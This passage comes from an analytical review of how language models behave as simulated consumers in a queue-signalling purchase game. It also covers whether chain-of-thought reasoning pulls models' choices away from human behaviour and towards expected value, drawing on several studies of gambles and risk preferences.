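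A model can also have a small distance from people overall and still make very different choices. In the half-informed condition, Llama-70B came within 0.04 of people, tied with Qwen-72B for the best match. But it ordered 88.5% of the time when the wait was two weeks and stopped ordering at three weeks, while people's purchases declined gradually and never reached zero. Llama-70B ordered more often than people at one wait and less often at another, and these differences offset each other. Such a model would predict total orders roughly correctly but would be wrong about how customers respond to a longer queue.

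Making the models' answers more random brought them closer to people's in only one condition. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each next word. As Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 4.0 for Qwen-32B, using the best of several sampling methods at each setting, the model's distance from people fell from 0.22 to 0.10 in the no-informed condition but stayed at 0.14 or 0.15 in the half-informed condition. This makes some sense, because when the queue carries no information, people differ from the payoff-only rule mainly by being less consistent and more patient, and random orders at longer waits imitate both. The gap has a different cause when the queue is informative, and added randomness does not reduce it.

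### Were these good choices?

The models rank in nearly the reverse order when measured against the Bayesian solution, which is to order at one week, refuse at two and order at three. DeepSeek and Qwen-32B followed this solution at one week and moved towards it at three weeks when the signal appeared. GPT-4 did not follow it at one week.

GPT-4's refusals to buy at a one-week wait are thus mistakes in the same direction as people's. Against optimal opponents, each refusal lowers the payoff by 0.22 on average. But GPT-4 played against copies of itself, which didn't play optimally either, and this changes what buyers could infer from the queue. The next table is an original calculation. It uses GPT-4's purchase rates in the half-informed condition and assumes that its rate at longer waits was zero and that its informed consumers chose correctly.

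| Wait | Chance of high value in GPT-4's market | Average payoff from ordering | GPT-4's rate of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 32% | 4.12 | 11.7% |
| 2 weeks | 81% | 4.84 | 0% |
| 3 weeks | 100% | 4.50 | 0% |

The uninformed copies hardly ever ordered, so almost every order came from a buyer who knew the product was good. A single earlier order was therefore strong evidence of high value, much stronger than in the solved game, where uninformed consumers always order when the wait is one week. A two-week wait raised the chance of high value to 81% and ordering was worth 0.84 more than refusing, but GPT-4 refused.

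So the caution at one week was a smaller mistake than the one at two weeks. A consumer who always made the best choice while the other copies went on as before would have earned about 0.30 more per decision than GPT-4, and more than 60% of that gain would have come from ordering at two weeks. The queue was easy to interpret because the uninformed copies had stayed out of the market, but none of them used the information it gave.

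Llama-70B made a different error: at two weeks, it ordered more often when others might be informed, although an order lost more in that condition. These orders are a mistake against optimal opponents and a slightly worse one against copies of itself. If it always ordered at one week, the chance of high value at two weeks in its market was about 42%, which makes an order worth 3.48. The same order would be worth 3.75 in the no-informed condition, where the model usually refused.

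Its refusal at three weeks, however, was correct, even though the solved game calls for an order there. So many uninformed copies ordered at two weeks that worthless products often reached a three-week wait, and the chance of high value was only about 68%. The model may have refused just because a three-week wait wasn't worth it at even odds, but we can't tell from the choice alone.

DeepSeek's impressive figure at three weeks is open to a similar doubt. Ordering at three weeks is right only if few uninformed consumers order at two, and it becomes a mistake if about one in five do. DeepSeek's overall purchase rate suggests that it ordered at two weeks much more often than that. In the no-informed condition, its rate was 0.06 away from people's 55%, so it was about 49% or 61%. Because DeepSeek almost never ordered at three weeks, it could not have exceeded two orders per product, which rules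 out 61%. A rate of 49% requires ordering at two weeks in well over half of cases. If it did the same with informed consumers present, the chance of high value at three weeks was around 70% or lower, and each three-week order lost at least 0.50 on average.

DeepSeek would then have correctly treated a long queue as good news, but without allowing for the many people in it who had no more information than it did. People often make the same error, which is more sophisticated than ignoring the queue. The model could hardly have detected the error from its instructions, which describe the rules but not how the other consumers tend to behave.

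Most of the same models had no trouble with a signal stated in words. In another of the simulated experiments, a manufacturer sent a supplier a message about expected demand, and the supplier decided how much capacity to build. Each extra unit in the message raised capacity by 0.62 units when Llama-70B played the supplier and by 0.72 units when Qwen-72B did. Only Llama-3B's suppliers practically ignored the message. The message was explicitly about demand, whereas the consumer has to realize unprompted that the number of weeks until delivery is a sign of quality.

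### The reasoning of Llama-70B

The only evidence of how the models reasoned in this experiment is one paragraph in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper. It paraphrases what they call the "thinking" process of Llama-70B, which they use as a guide to the models' reasoning. The appendix quotes no trace from the queue game, and its closing pages contain distributions of answers with no further reasoning.

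The comparison of 4.75 with 4.00 comes from this paraphrase and applies to a one-week wait with no informed consumers. When some consumers are informed, Llama-70B tends to "ignore decisions made by former consumers and behave rationally". Zhang and colleagues say this is why its choices differ from people's.

The word "rationally" is fair for the no-informed condition. In the half-informed condition, the model discards evidence, which is not rational even when it leads to the right action, as it does at one week. The paragraph's only worked example therefore uses a wait at which a consumer would act the same way whether they ignored the queue or understood it.

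At two weeks, comparing payoffs doesn't explain the choices. A model that compared 3.75 with 4.00 would refuse to order in both conditions. Llama-70B ordered 18.6% of the time without informed consumers, already more than the calculation allows, and 88.5% of the time in the half-informed condition. Something about the half-informed condition had a very large effect on its choices, and a model that ignored the earlier consumers would have had no reason to order more often.

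Both reports could be right if they describe different runs. Between the October 2025 version and the 2026 revision, Llama-70B's distance from people in the queue game changed from 0.28 to 0.19 in the no-informed condition and from 0.06 to 0.04 in the other. The figures for the other ten models stayed the same, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have rerun or reanalysed only Llama-70B. But the paragraph about its reasoning is the same in both versions, apart from the capital letters in the model's name, so it may accurately describe the older runs but not the newer ones.

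The October figures support this, though not conclusively. If Llama-70B had followed the payoff-only rule exactly in the no-informed condition, its purchase rate would have been 25% and its distance from people about 0.30, close to the October distance of 0.28. The revised distance of 0.19 corresponds to a purchase rate of about 36%, the rate that results from always ordering at one week and ordering 18.6% of the time at two.

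A difference in prompts could also be responsible. The standard prompt asked for a marked number but not for reasons, so the reasoning may come from runs in which Zhang and colleagues told the model to explain itself first. Such an instruction can change the model's choices.

Another possibility is that the reasoning didn't match the choice. Llama-70B could have written the payoff comparison in some runs and something else in others, or written it and then ordered anyway. The paragraph doesn't say how many traces mentioned the earlier consumers, and it includes no traces for a two-week wait, so we can't tell whether this happened. It shows only that in at least some runs, the model worked out the payoffs at even odds and went no further.

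The other models have no reported traces. DeepSeek's traces at three weeks would be particularly useful, because its choices there suggest that it took the queue into account. Llama-70B's payoff comparison can't be generalized to all 11 models, because DeepSeek's purchases contradict it.

### Newer models and fuller traces

Kong and colleagues provide better evidence on the reasoning because in every run they told GPT-4o to write it out step by step before deciding. They gave the model the instructions from the human experiment and simulated 208 groups of four without informed consumers and 442 with them, as many markets as in the original experiment. Each group saw a single product, so no simulated consumer could remember an earlier round.

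GPT-4o applied the payoff-only rule in its traces, computing the expected value of ordering as 4 minus the wait plus 1.75 and comparing it with 4. The traces did not mention what other consumers had done or anything the wait might reveal, in either condition.

GPT-4o's choices agreed with its traces much better than Llama-70B's did. It ordered only at one week and reproduced neither human finding. In the statistical model, the presence of informed consumers slightly raised GPT-4o's purchases at one week (a coefficient of 0.59), whereas it lowered people's purchases in the original human sample (−1.14). Kong and colleagues describe GPT-4o's decisions in the two conditions as identical. The nonzero coefficient means they weren't exactly identical, but in a probit regression a coefficient of that size can come from a rise in the purchase rate from 95% to 99%. The difference was also only borderline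 statistically significant, so a few stray answers could account for it.

The original experiment has been public since 2016, so a model could repeat its results from training data. Kong and colleagues point out that such a model should have reproduced the human findings under the ordinary prompt, and GPT-4o did not.

GPT-4o is an ordinary model, like the 11 above. Kong and colleagues repeated the test with three models trained to reason at length before answering: GPT-5 (August 2025 release), Claude 4.0 Sonnet in thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1. Given only the standard instructions, all three also failed to reproduce the human results in the queue game.

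It may have been enough to make them choose well. Kong and colleagues report only whether these three models succeeded or failed, not how often they ordered at each wait. A model that applied the payoff-only rule would fail to match people, but so would one that solved the game perfectly, because it would order at one week whether or not anyone was informed. GPT-4o's traces rule out the possibility that it solved the game perfectly, but the published result for the other three models is compatible with both explanations.

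No rerun on a model released in 2026 appears to have been published. The models in this section are at least one generation behind those people use now, and several of the 11 that Zhang and colleagues tested were already old when the revision came out. Current models solve much harder probability problems, so they could probably compute the posterior at each wait easily if explicitly asked. Nobody seems to have checked whether they would compute it when asked only to decide on a purchase. A rerun would need to use informed consumers who reliably choose correctly and report purchase rates at every wait. Otherwise, a model that draws the right inference from the queue and one that ignores it could both be counted as failures.

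## Did writing out the reasoning make the choices worse?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether telling Llama-70B to reason changed what it chose. In the queue game, the instruction made its purchases less like people's. The model's purchases probably also became more profitable, at least when no consumers were informed, because people in that condition place many orders that lose money on average.

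### Three versions of the prompt

The comparison covers all nine simulated experiments, at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. One version of the prompt didn't tell the model to reason. The free version added only "Explain your reasoning process first". The staged version told the model to follow a sequence of steps, which for the queue game included expectation, sensitivity and the cost of waiting.

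This table gives the distance between Llama-70B's overall purchase rate and people's in the queue game.

| Informed consumers | Temperature | No instruction | Free instruction | Staged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Half | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

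The free instruction moved the purchase rate away from people's in all six rows. The staged version moved it closer in all six, though by only 0.01 in two of them.

Chance alone could probably shift the overall purchase rate by about 0.01 or 0.02 between two runs of the same prompt. The increase of 0.09 at temperature 1.0 with no informed consumers is much too large to be chance. With half the consumers informed, each increase of 0.02 might be chance, although the same increase at all three temperatures makes that less likely.

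The free instruction usually had the opposite effect, reducing 17 of the 24 distances of this kind that the nine experiments produce at temperature 1.0. The staged version reduced only 14. It did relatively well in the queue game but relatively badly elsewhere.

### Further from people, closer to the best choice

The instruction changed Llama-70B's purchases most when nobody was informed, and so there was no signal to miss. We therefore can't conclude from the change in purchases that the instruction led the model to write out a payoff comparison, and that the comparison drew it away from the signal.

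The distances fit a different explanation. People bought about 55% of the time in that condition, so the distances at temperature 1.0 correspond to purchase rates of 38% with no instruction, 29% with the free instruction and 39% with staged reasoning. Rates above 55% could also give these distances, but only if the model bought heavily at waits of three weeks or more. The payoff-only rule, the best rule here, gives a rate of 25%.

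These rates imply quite different numbers of bad purchases. If someone always orders when the wait is one week, every further order for that product comes at a longer wait and loses at least 0.25 on average. Per 100 products, Llama-70B would have placed about 52 of these losing orders with no instruction, 16 with the free instruction and 56 with staged reasoning. At temperature 0.5, the staged version came closer to people, within 0.04, because it made more of the mistakes they make. It must have placed around 100 losing orders per 100 products.

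When half the consumers are informed, the distance between the model's overall purchase rate and people's can't show whether the model used the wait as a signal. If all uninformed buyers follow the game's solution, ordering when the wait is one week or three, they order in about 45% of their decisions. If they all follow the payoff-only rule instead, they order in about 36%. But a buyer who ignored the wait and ordered at random 45% of the time would have the same overall rate as one who followed the solution, and so the same distance from people. To tell whether reasoning helped or hurt the model's use of the queue, we would need the purchase rates at each wait, reported separately for each version of the prompt.

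### A baseline that may include reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt doesn't tell the model to reason, but the model can still do so. The prompt allows up to 300 words, which is more than enough to compare 4.75 with 4.00.

Models often write out reasoning when they have room to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models questions in mathematics, logic and language in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). On grade-school mathematics problems, nearly every answer was long enough to contain reasoning when the prompt had no instruction about showing work. About a third were still long enough when the prompt forbade showing work under any circumstances. Some long answers only restate the question, but most of the long mathematics answers they examined contained reasoning.

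Ariel and colleagues forced the model to answer without reasoning by writing the opening of its answer and stopping the model a few words later. On competition mathematics, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off gained 2.7 percentage points from chain of thought compared with answers it gave on request, and 16.0 points compared with forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, switching between these baselines also changed which model gained more.

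The distances in the queue game therefore measure the effect of an instruction to reason, which may be much smaller than the effect of reasoning itself. In a cleaner test, which would be easy to build, the experimenter would write the answer marker and let the model add only a 1 or a 0.

It is also not entirely clear which prompt produced which of Zhang and colleagues' results. Their appendix lists Llama-70B's average orders in an inventory task as 9.95 and 9.50 and mentions no reasoning instruction. Their figures for the same task with the instruction are nearly identical, at 9.957 and 9.505. Some of the model's main results may therefore come from runs that included the instruction.

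### Removing one stage at a time

Zhang and colleagues used the staged prompt to test which parts of the reasoning mattered. They replaced one stage with a statement that its information was unknown, had the model generate its decision again, and measured whether its choices moved closer to people's choices or further from them. This is better evidence than reading the reasoning, because it shows how changing the text affects the choice.

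In the queue game, the most influential stages were expectation and sensitivity analysis, and reasoning about the cost of waiting. Judging by their names, none of these stages seems to ask the model to consider what the earlier buyers might have known. The model could do so in the expectation stage by revising the 50% chance of high value before averaging, but it could just as well calculate from the payoffs alone. The waiting-cost stage treats the wait as an expense. So the test shows that payoff reasoning affected the purchases, but it can't show how a stage about the other consumers would have affected them.

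Zhang and colleagues group the queue game with three other experiments in which some stages brought the choices closer to people's but the complete prompt did not. They suggest that other stages in the same chain can offset the helpful ones. The queue game's place in this group is hard to reconcile with their own distances, which show choices closer to people's under the complete staged prompt than under the prompt with no instruction in every row for that game. They may have based the grouping on different runs, or on a summary across settings that hides the improvement.

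The method also has a weakness, because calling a stage's information unknown differs from leaving the stage out. In the instructions, each week of waiting costs 1.00, so later text that calls the waiting cost unknown contradicts them. The model might order less just because of that contradiction.

### Inventory orders and repeated decisions

Reasoning had a better effect in the inventory task. Llama-70B ran a shop for 25 days, buying widgets for $1 and selling them for $2. The total of three dice set each day's demand. In one condition, the shop paid for its stock when ordering and collected the price at each sale. In the other, it received the profit margin when ordering and paid back $2 for every widget left over. The profit is the same either way, and the best order is 10 or 11 widgets a day, but people order more than 10.5 on average in the first condition and fewer in the second.

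With the instruction to reason, Llama-70B's average order rose from 9.197 to 9.957 in the first condition and from 7.934 to 9.505 in the second. Both averages moved towards people's and towards the best order. In the queue game, Llama-70B's purchase rate with nobody informed started between the best rate and people's, so moving towards one meant moving away from the other. A tendency for reasoning to improve choices would explain both results.

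Two tasks are limited evidence, though. In another inventory experiment, with a high-margin product, the free instruction moved the model's choices further from people's at temperature 1.0 but closer at 0.5 and 1.5. Even in the widget task, reasoning made the model less human in one respect. It shrank the difference between the two payment conditions, which the original experiment was designed to test, from 1.26 widgets to 0.45.

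Zhang and colleagues then looked for habits in the staged reasoning that were associated with a poor match with people. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, read Llama-70B's traces and scored how far each one averaged past observations, adjusted to recent outcomes, or justified repeating the same action because of uncertainty or caution. The last habit, which they call "constant action freezing", was most consistently associated with a poor match. In inventory, auction and capacity decisions, Llama-70B often stuck to one number, while people kept changing theirs in response to recent results, even when this gained them nothing.

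Freezing makes a model a poor imitation of people, but it is often sensible. Demand for widgets on one day doesn't affect demand the next, so a good manager would choose 10 or 11 and stick with it. Freezing does harm when the model settles on a bad number and stops correcting it, which Zhang and colleagues think happened in several experiments. Their evidence is a correlation between one model's scores and another model's distance from people, so whatever caused the mismatch may also have caused the freezing. Freezing probably explains little in the queue game, where the answer is only yes or no and how often a buyer orders determines how much the buyer's answers vary.

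### Other tasks on which reasoning hurts

For most of the tasks above, a worse result meant a worse match with people. On other tasks, reasoning has also led models to more wrong answers. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which deliberation makes people do worse, and tested the models of the time on them. Chain of thought lowered the performance of most models on three of the six: learning an artificial grammar from examples, recognizing faces, and learning categories with exceptions.

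The task with exceptions resembles the purchase decision most closely. A model had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique color that identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get every label right without reasoning and 12.5 with it. When it reasoned, it tended to get stuck at about eight correct out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to favor a rule that seemed general over the exact answers already in the prompt. A payoff comparison is also a simple rule that is easy to put into words, and it may similarly lead a model to overlook the evidence in the queue. This is only an analogy, since their experiment involved no other people.

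On the grammar task, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. Because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole gap. A fairer measure is the drop within GPT-4o, from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drop.

Reasoning did not reliably hurt performance on the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues call its effects on them mixed in the version published in 2025. One task was to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. People do badly at this when they deliberate, probably because they can't hold all the features in memory. A model has the whole list in its prompt, and reasoning helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every level of difficulty. A shopping agent that compares product descriptions similarly has them in its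 prompt.

A newer experiment comes closer to the inference in the queue game. Someone who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew all had passed would have said so. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models draw conclusions like this in *Entertain, then Cancel*, changing only how much each model reasoned. More reasoning made 30 of 40 open reasoning models, and GPT-5, less likely to draw the usual conclusion from "some", from "or" (which usually suggests "not both"), or from both words.

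They also cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked for an answer at each. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B concluded "not all" in 36% of cases. This rose to 52% after the first 128 tokens (word pieces), then fell to 1% by the end of the reasoning. The model supported the inference early in its reasoning, but later checked the sentence against strict logic and dropped the inference.

To interpret an empty queue, a model similarly has to infer what the lack of orders means from what an informed buyer would have done. It could conceivably mention the other buyers early on, then ignore them and rely on the arithmetic. Cutting off queue-game traces in the same way would test whether this happens.

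Kou and colleagues also found evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models miss what people mean. The same extra reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's understanding of indirect answers by 17.5 points on one set of questions. Against the trend, DeepSeek-V4 inferred "not all" from "some" more often when it reasoned. Reading "some" literally isn't an error, since "some of the students passed" is still true if all of them did.

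When questions have clear right and wrong answers, reasoning can introduce errors by going on too long. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that, across 4,183 questions, chain of thought made 750 of the correct answers from MedGemma, a medical model, wrong and corrected 512 wrong ones. In one case the model recognized a poisoning and named the right antidote, then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models also tended to fail more when they reasoned longer on tasks about what other people believe. This could be because models write more about harder questions, but limiting their reasoning also reduced the failures.

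Some of the reported harm has little to do with judgment. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), chain of thought lowered the accuracy of seven of nine models on one legal task by 8.8 to 37.2 points. One suggested cause is that these models stopped following the multiple-choice format while reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may have kept to the format better, gained 19.2 points.

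### When reasoning should help

Writing out the reasoning helps most clearly in mathematics. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found that it raised three models' scores by 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps of computation before it produces the next word, and writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them. Written reasoning was redundant on tasks that needed fewer steps.

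By this account, reasoning should help more with interpreting the queue than with comparing payoffs, because the payoff comparison takes one line, while finding the chance of high value at a two-week wait takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. An instruction to explain gives the model room for this calculation but doesn't indicate that it is needed.

Newer models may respond differently to the instruction to reason step by step. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. In ordinary models, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy but also made some answers less consistent. For instance, there were fewer questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got right all 25 times. This is compatible with the freezing that Zhang and colleagues found, because a model can stick to one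 number within a simulated career and still choose a different number in the next run. In models already trained to reason, the instruction raised scores by about 3 points for two and lowered them by about 3 for the third. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) also found only marginal gains from a plain reasoning prompt in such models, and worked examples from the test's own dataset made them perform significantly worse.

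Switching a model's built-in reasoning on or off tests this more directly, and the harm is less consistent in such tests. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models on simple questions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual letters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning on some tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

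Zhang and colleagues' comparison would have to be partly redesigned to be repeated on the strongest current models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An experimenter could still vary the amount of reasoning where a model allows it, but would have no version without reasoning as a baseline.

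## Does reasoning push models towards expected value in other choices?

A plain choice between gambles involves no earlier buyers and no hidden signal. The experimenter states the odds, so comparing expected values uses all the available information. If reasoning moves a model towards the higher average payoff here, a missed signal can't be the cause. Evidence from gambles suggests that reasoning usually has this effect, although large sums of money and small changes in the question can weaken it.

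### Predicting what people will choose

The pull towards expected value was already visible before reasoning models went on sale. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time on 9,831 problems from a public dataset of human choices. At least 15 people had faced each problem, such as choosing between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. In one version of the task, the model predicted a single person's choice. In another, it predicted the share of people choosing each gamble, and in a third, it made the choice itself as a simulated participant.

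When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its predictions of individual people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. Without reasoning, the correlation was 0.28. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the same rule.

For yes-or-no choices, the mean squared error that Liu and colleagues report equals the share of choices that disagree with the rule. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would take the better gamble about 97% of the time when it reasoned and 64% of the time when it didn't. People's choices agreed with the rule about 74% of the time, so GPT-4o's predictions overestimated human rationality with reasoning and underestimated it without.

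More capable models tended to overestimate people's rationality more. With chain of thought, the correlation between the model's answers and the expected-value rule was 0.57 for the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for Llama-3-70B and 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4o also followed the rule closely when it simulated a participant (0.90). When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

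But reasoning also improved the predictions in one respect. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices rose from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, models sometimes seem to have ignored the odds. GPT-4-Turbo's answers without reasoning were best described as a mixture of two strategies, one that used the stated probabilities and one that treated all outcomes as equally likely. So reasoning helped partly by making models take the odds into account, as people do. But it also made the answers too uniform. They hardly varied from one run to the next, and a model that gives the same answer for every simulated person can't reproduce a 60–40 split.

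### Inferring what people want

In the second task, the model worked in the opposite direction, judging what a person liked from what they had chosen. Someone who takes one candy over two others shows a stronger liking for it than someone who takes it when nothing else is available. In an earlier psychology experiment, people had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for the target item. In a second version, the items were electric shocks, and a person who accepts one shock to avoid two reveals very little.

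People's rankings in that experiment closely followed a Bayesian calculation that assumes the chooser usually takes whatever they value most. GPT-4o's rankings did too when it reasoned. Its ranking of the candy choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.65 without reasoning. For the shocks, the correlation was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.51 without.

People also expect others to be more rational than they actually are. This may be why human readers find simulated choices believable even when they are too rational.

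The same assumption could lead to large losses in the queue game, where a three-week wait is proof of a good product only if uninformed buyers never order at two weeks.

### Models that reason by default

Newer experiments compare models that reason before answering with models that don't. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) first checked whether each model's choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Models with thinking switched on passed these checks more often, across several families and sizes.

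Tak and colleagues then had Qwen3-4B, a small model, choose between a sure amount and a stated chance of a larger one while in thinking mode. Its choices switched almost immediately to the gamble at the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. It also took the stated odds nearly at face value, whereas people often act as if a small chance were larger than it is. The researchers judged models without thinking too inconsistent for this analysis, so their main estimates don't measure how much thinking changed the choices.

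This table, from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), shows the share of trials in which each of several other models took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less | Both worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
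| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

The newer models nearly always followed expected value when it favoured one option. They were cautious only when the options had equal expected value, in which case they mostly kept the sure amount. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the table, took more than half of the gambles with a lower expected value than the sure amount. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways.

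*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using the same gambles with 20 models and 360 people. Ge and colleagues took three pairs of gambles and varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, how the prompt presented the odds, and whether it asked for an explanation. Each model answered every version ten times. They then compared the pattern of choices with that of an imaginary agent who always maximises the average payoff.

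The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary agent. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat had correlations below 0.5. Reversing the order of the options often changed a conversational model's choice but hardly affected the reasoning models.

Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42. People's correlation with the payoff-maximising agent was 0.14, far below the 0.48 in the older dataset, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Such a human benchmark depends heavily on the choice of gambles, and three pairs is a small sample.

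Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models closer to the payoff-maximising agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, especially the conversational models. In the queue game, asking Llama-70B to reason freely also brought its purchase rate closer to the payoff-only rule when nobody was informed. When models write more mathematics, however, they don't reliably use it more accurately, and Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after.

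### When nobody states the odds

In half of their design, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a record of past outcomes. Instead of "70% chance of $100", a model might see a list of 20 payoffs, 15 of them $100 and five of them nothing. Other lists had 100 payoffs. The model only read the list, whereas people in some experiments try the gambles themselves and learn from the results.

All the leading models moved away from expected value when they had to work from a list. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. The conversational models moved a long way and became more like people. Smaller open models trained to reason also lost much of their advantage. People instead came closer to expected value when they saw the list.

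Some of this drop may come from the short lists rather than from mistakes by the models. A gamble with a 70% chance of winning might show 15 wins in a list of 20 outcomes, which is 75%. If two gambles are close in expected value, that difference can change which one looks better, so a model that averaged the list perfectly could still disagree with a benchmark that uses the true odds. Many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20, as we would expect if short lists caused part of the drop.

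Tak and colleagues found another departure from expected value when the odds of one bet were unknown. They offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet of the same size on an unknown mixture. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the unknown mixture was worse, so the average payoff gave no reason to prefer either bet. In its thinking mode, the model still strongly preferred the known odds. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, is also common in people.

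So the pull towards expected value is strongest when the prompt supplies the probability.

### Where the pull weakens

Whether models choose by expected value depends a great deal on the size of the stakes. For *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to analyse. One set of questions offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against a sure amount. Fish and colleagues observe that models often treat such questions as maths problems. Fourteen of the 29 got exactly the score they would get by always choosing by expected value, and the models' scores varied about a tenth as much as those of 547 people.

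With prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, the same models valued gambles at an average of 32% below their expected value. For a 50% chance of winning $1,000, which has an expected value of $500, that would mean accepting about $340 for certain instead. Grok 4.3 valued the gambles 5% below expected value, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued them 51% below.

One question offered a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million, worth $100,000 on average, and $30,000 for certain. Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble. Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment and wrote that "expected value isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision". That is sensible advice for most people, because the first $30,000 usually matters more to them than the next $30,000. The payoffs in the queue game are all below $10, so they resemble the small gambles for which models tend to just calculate the expected value.

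Caution is also common when a model has no room to calculate. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments by producing a single token. Each investment had a stated average return and a stated standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. All 12 models gave up some average return for lower risk. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices as

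value = average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²),

where β is zero for someone who cares only about the average return and higher for someone more cautious. The estimates ran from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose one investment returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. The formula favours the riskier one if β is below about 0.0057, so Qwen3-8B should pick it and Ministral-3-8B should not.

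Their result fits the idea that reasoning reduces a model's caution, but a year's investment differs from a $10 bet, and they did not repeat the task with reasoning allowed. An older comparison also did not test the same model with and without reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, stand in for survey respondents who had chosen between lotteries. Both models were more cautious than the real respondents overall, but o1-mini was less cautious than GPT-4o.

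*Behavioral Economics of AI* provides the clearest evidence against a general trend towards rationality. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to its six questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

That paper's standard of rationality is expected utility, which allows for caution, so not all of these questions measure a pull towards expected value. In one of them, the participant gets $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second scenario, the participant gets $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the sure option in the first and gamble in the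 second. That is inconsistent, but expected value doesn't favour any of the options because each is worth $1,500 on average.

The models also date from 2023 and 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length. A model can become larger without reasoning more. In the same data, answers that the models labelled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational than those they labelled intuitive. This is weak support for an effect of reasoning because the models labelled their own answers, but it agrees with the newer experiments.

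On the ten questions about beliefs, larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, its smaller version to five and its predecessor to two. This is relevant to the queue game, where the mistake is in what the model believes. But some of these questions require the model to state a probability, which it never has to do in the queue game.

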